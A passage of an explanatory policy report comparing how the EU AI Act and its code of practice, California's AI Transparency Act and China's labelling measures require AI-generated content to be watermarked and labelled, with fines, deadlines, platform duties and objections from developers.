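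The duties took effect on August 2, 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus had entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cobalt. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking content. This was the only Article 50 deadline it extended, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish report published on December 2, announced that the marking duty now applied. Nobody has to go back and mark content made before August 2.

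Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

The act doesn't specify how to mark content, but *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out steps that companies can sign up to. For pictures, audio, video and text in documents, a signatory adds a signed record to the file's metadata and a hidden watermark to the content. For plain text of more than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), the code requires only a watermark. The signatory must also provide a free detector and let users download its result as a signed file with a hash of the content and a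 timestamp. The code doesn't mention C2PA, but IPTC (2026) says no other technology meets the code's description of signed metadata.

Signing the code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, for example by comparing its methods with the code's, and can expect more requests for information from regulators. The code is therefore a default that is awkward to refuse, unlike UELMA's optional rule.

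About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by November 18, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. That section is also open to companies that only sell marking tools, so the count overstates the number of AI generators the section covers. xAI, Midjourney, Apple and Adobe are not on the list.

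The list doesn't reliably show who marks their output. Adobe's image generator, Firefly, already attaches Content Credentials by default, while Katz reported in August that Midjourney attached none and had set no date to start. Several files in the September platform test lacked valid Content Credentials, but systems already on the market at the time had until December to comply.

### California and China

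California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January 1. It applies to generative systems that have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. Their providers must embed a hard-to-remove disclosure in the images, video and audio the systems generate, and must give the public a free tool for reading it. The requirement does not cover text.

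Two more duties take effect later, according to Katz. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows recognised standards, show it to users and not remove it. From January 1, 2028, phones, cameras and voice recorders must create provenance records by default, though makers may let owners switch this off. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a breach lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which would be serious for a small company but minor for the largest ones.

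China's labelling measures have applied since September 1, 2025. Companies that offer AI generation to the public must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A mandatory national standard specifies the form of both labels. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find. If they find none, but the uploader declares AI use or their software detects signs of it, they mark the post as possibly or probably AI-generated. The measures set no fines and leave punishment to regulators under existing laws. WeChat, Douyin and Weibo announced labelling rules for their users as the measures took effect. Those announcements don't show what share of AI content the platforms label.

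### Compared with the duties for official texts

The table compares the marking laws with the rules for official legal texts.

| | UELMA | EU Official Journal | EU AI Act and its code | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Publishing only online, or choosing to make the online text official | Every issue | Offering a generative system | More than a million monthly users | Offering AI generation to the public |
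| What the law specifies | A result | A result, since 2024 | A result, with methods in the code | A mark that is hard to remove | A national standard |
| Duty on those who pass copies on | None | None | None for platforms, only encouragement | Platforms, from 2027 | Platforms |
| Duty to preserve | Permanent | Unlimited | Detectors must still read old marks | No archive of content | Logs, in some cases |

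The AI laws are much harder to avoid than UELMA, because a company can't escape them by declining to call its output official. It can still look for gaps in the definitions, though. The EU's duty covers AI systems, including open-source ones, but not a model released on its own. Texas found a similar gap when it decided that storing paper bills in an archive counted as publishing them.

The EU took the same position on technology as it had for its Official Journal. Marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The code gives researchers free access to the detectors, so they can measure how often a mark survives cropping or compression. But recognised benchmarks do not exist yet, and until they do, signatories may rely on their own documented tests, which regulators can review. This means outsiders can show that a watermark often fails but cannot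 show that it breaches the legal requirement.

Official texts never needed a duty on intermediaries, because a reader who doubted a copy could go back to the publisher. Someone who sees a picture on a social network usually can't. The European Commission nevertheless says that platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duties under Article 50, and only encourages them to keep the marks. A separate EU law on online services requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation, and reading the marks could help them do that. The code also bars signatories from deliberately using their own AI tools to remove a record when editing a file, so a photograph's camera record should survive an edit by those tools.

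An example with assumed numbers shows why the gap for platforms matters. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 realistic pictures, of which AI made 100, and 80 of those 100 were marked by the tools that made them. If the platform loses half the marks and labels the remaining 40 pictures, AI made 60 of the 960 unlabeled pictures, or 6.3 percent. If the remaining tools also marked their output but the platform still lost half the marks, the share would fall to 50 in 950, or 5.3 percent. If the platform instead kept every mark from the current tools, the share would fall to 20 in 920, or 2.2 percent. Here, a duty on the platform reduces the share far more than extending the marking rule to the remaining tools, so California's 2027 rule may matter more than anything now in force in the EU.

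The laws differ most on preservation. Nobody has to keep an AI picture, and privacy rules favor deletion. Signatories of the EU code that log their output must limit how long they keep the logs and delete them once they are no longer needed. The code does preserve the means of checking marks. A company that retires a detector must replace it with one that can read the old marks, and a company that closes down must hand its detector to the regulators. If such a rule had applied to the makers of Data Seal, the free program for authenticating statutes, a regulator would have held a copy when they shut down.

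### Objections from developers and critics

Small developers object to the cost of marking. The EU guidelines let providers take that cost into account, but say that technical feasibility doesn't depend on a particular company's resources, so a two-person start-up can't use lack of money as an excuse. It can use someone else's marking tool, and if it has fewer than a million monthly users, it may charge heavy users of an expensive detector. Docker Hub's experience suggests that a shared tool helps with quality as well as cost. Google's Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading its SynthID watermark. California exempts small services, which avoids the cost problem but lets a forger choose one of those services.

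Massin also objects that new rules add complexity while the technology is still changing, and that overlapping labels could confuse people. One experiment gives the second objection some support, since labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. But this objection applies mainly to the visible labels that deployers must add, because the marks that providers must add are invisible and platforms decide how to show them.

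Marking is harder to ensure for open models. A developer that releases a model's weights has no duty to build in a watermark, though the Commission and the code both encourage it. Whoever turns the model into a product must mark its output, but someone who runs the model at home can delete the software that adds the mark, and the company that released the model can't stop them. So the code asks signatories with open licences only to advise users against removing marks. A watermark built into the weights would be harder to remove, but further training can weaken it. Extending the marking duty to everyone who publishes weights would burden many researchers and hobbyists and stop few people who want unmarked output.

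Critics also point out that people who mean to deceive will ignore the rules. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a leading candidate appeared to discuss rigging the vote. A marking law wouldn't have stopped somebody determined to make it. The EU law's labelling duty also exempts individuals who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional reasons and post them on social media. The best reply to this objection is that the provider's mark should still be in the file. Many people who share fakes use an ordinary commercial generator and don't try to remove the mark, so the marks will identify some of these fakes.

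Katz argues that unmarked material will attract suspicion as signing becomes normal. While platforms continue to discard provenance records, that suspicion would fall mostly on honest photographers. Signed records could matter sooner in court. According to Katz, a US advisory committee has drafted a rule of evidence for alleged deepfakes. The party objecting to a recording would first have to produce evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic, and a signed record would help a great deal with this. If the draft became law, anyone who expects to be in court would have a reason to sign recordings, even where no marking law applies.
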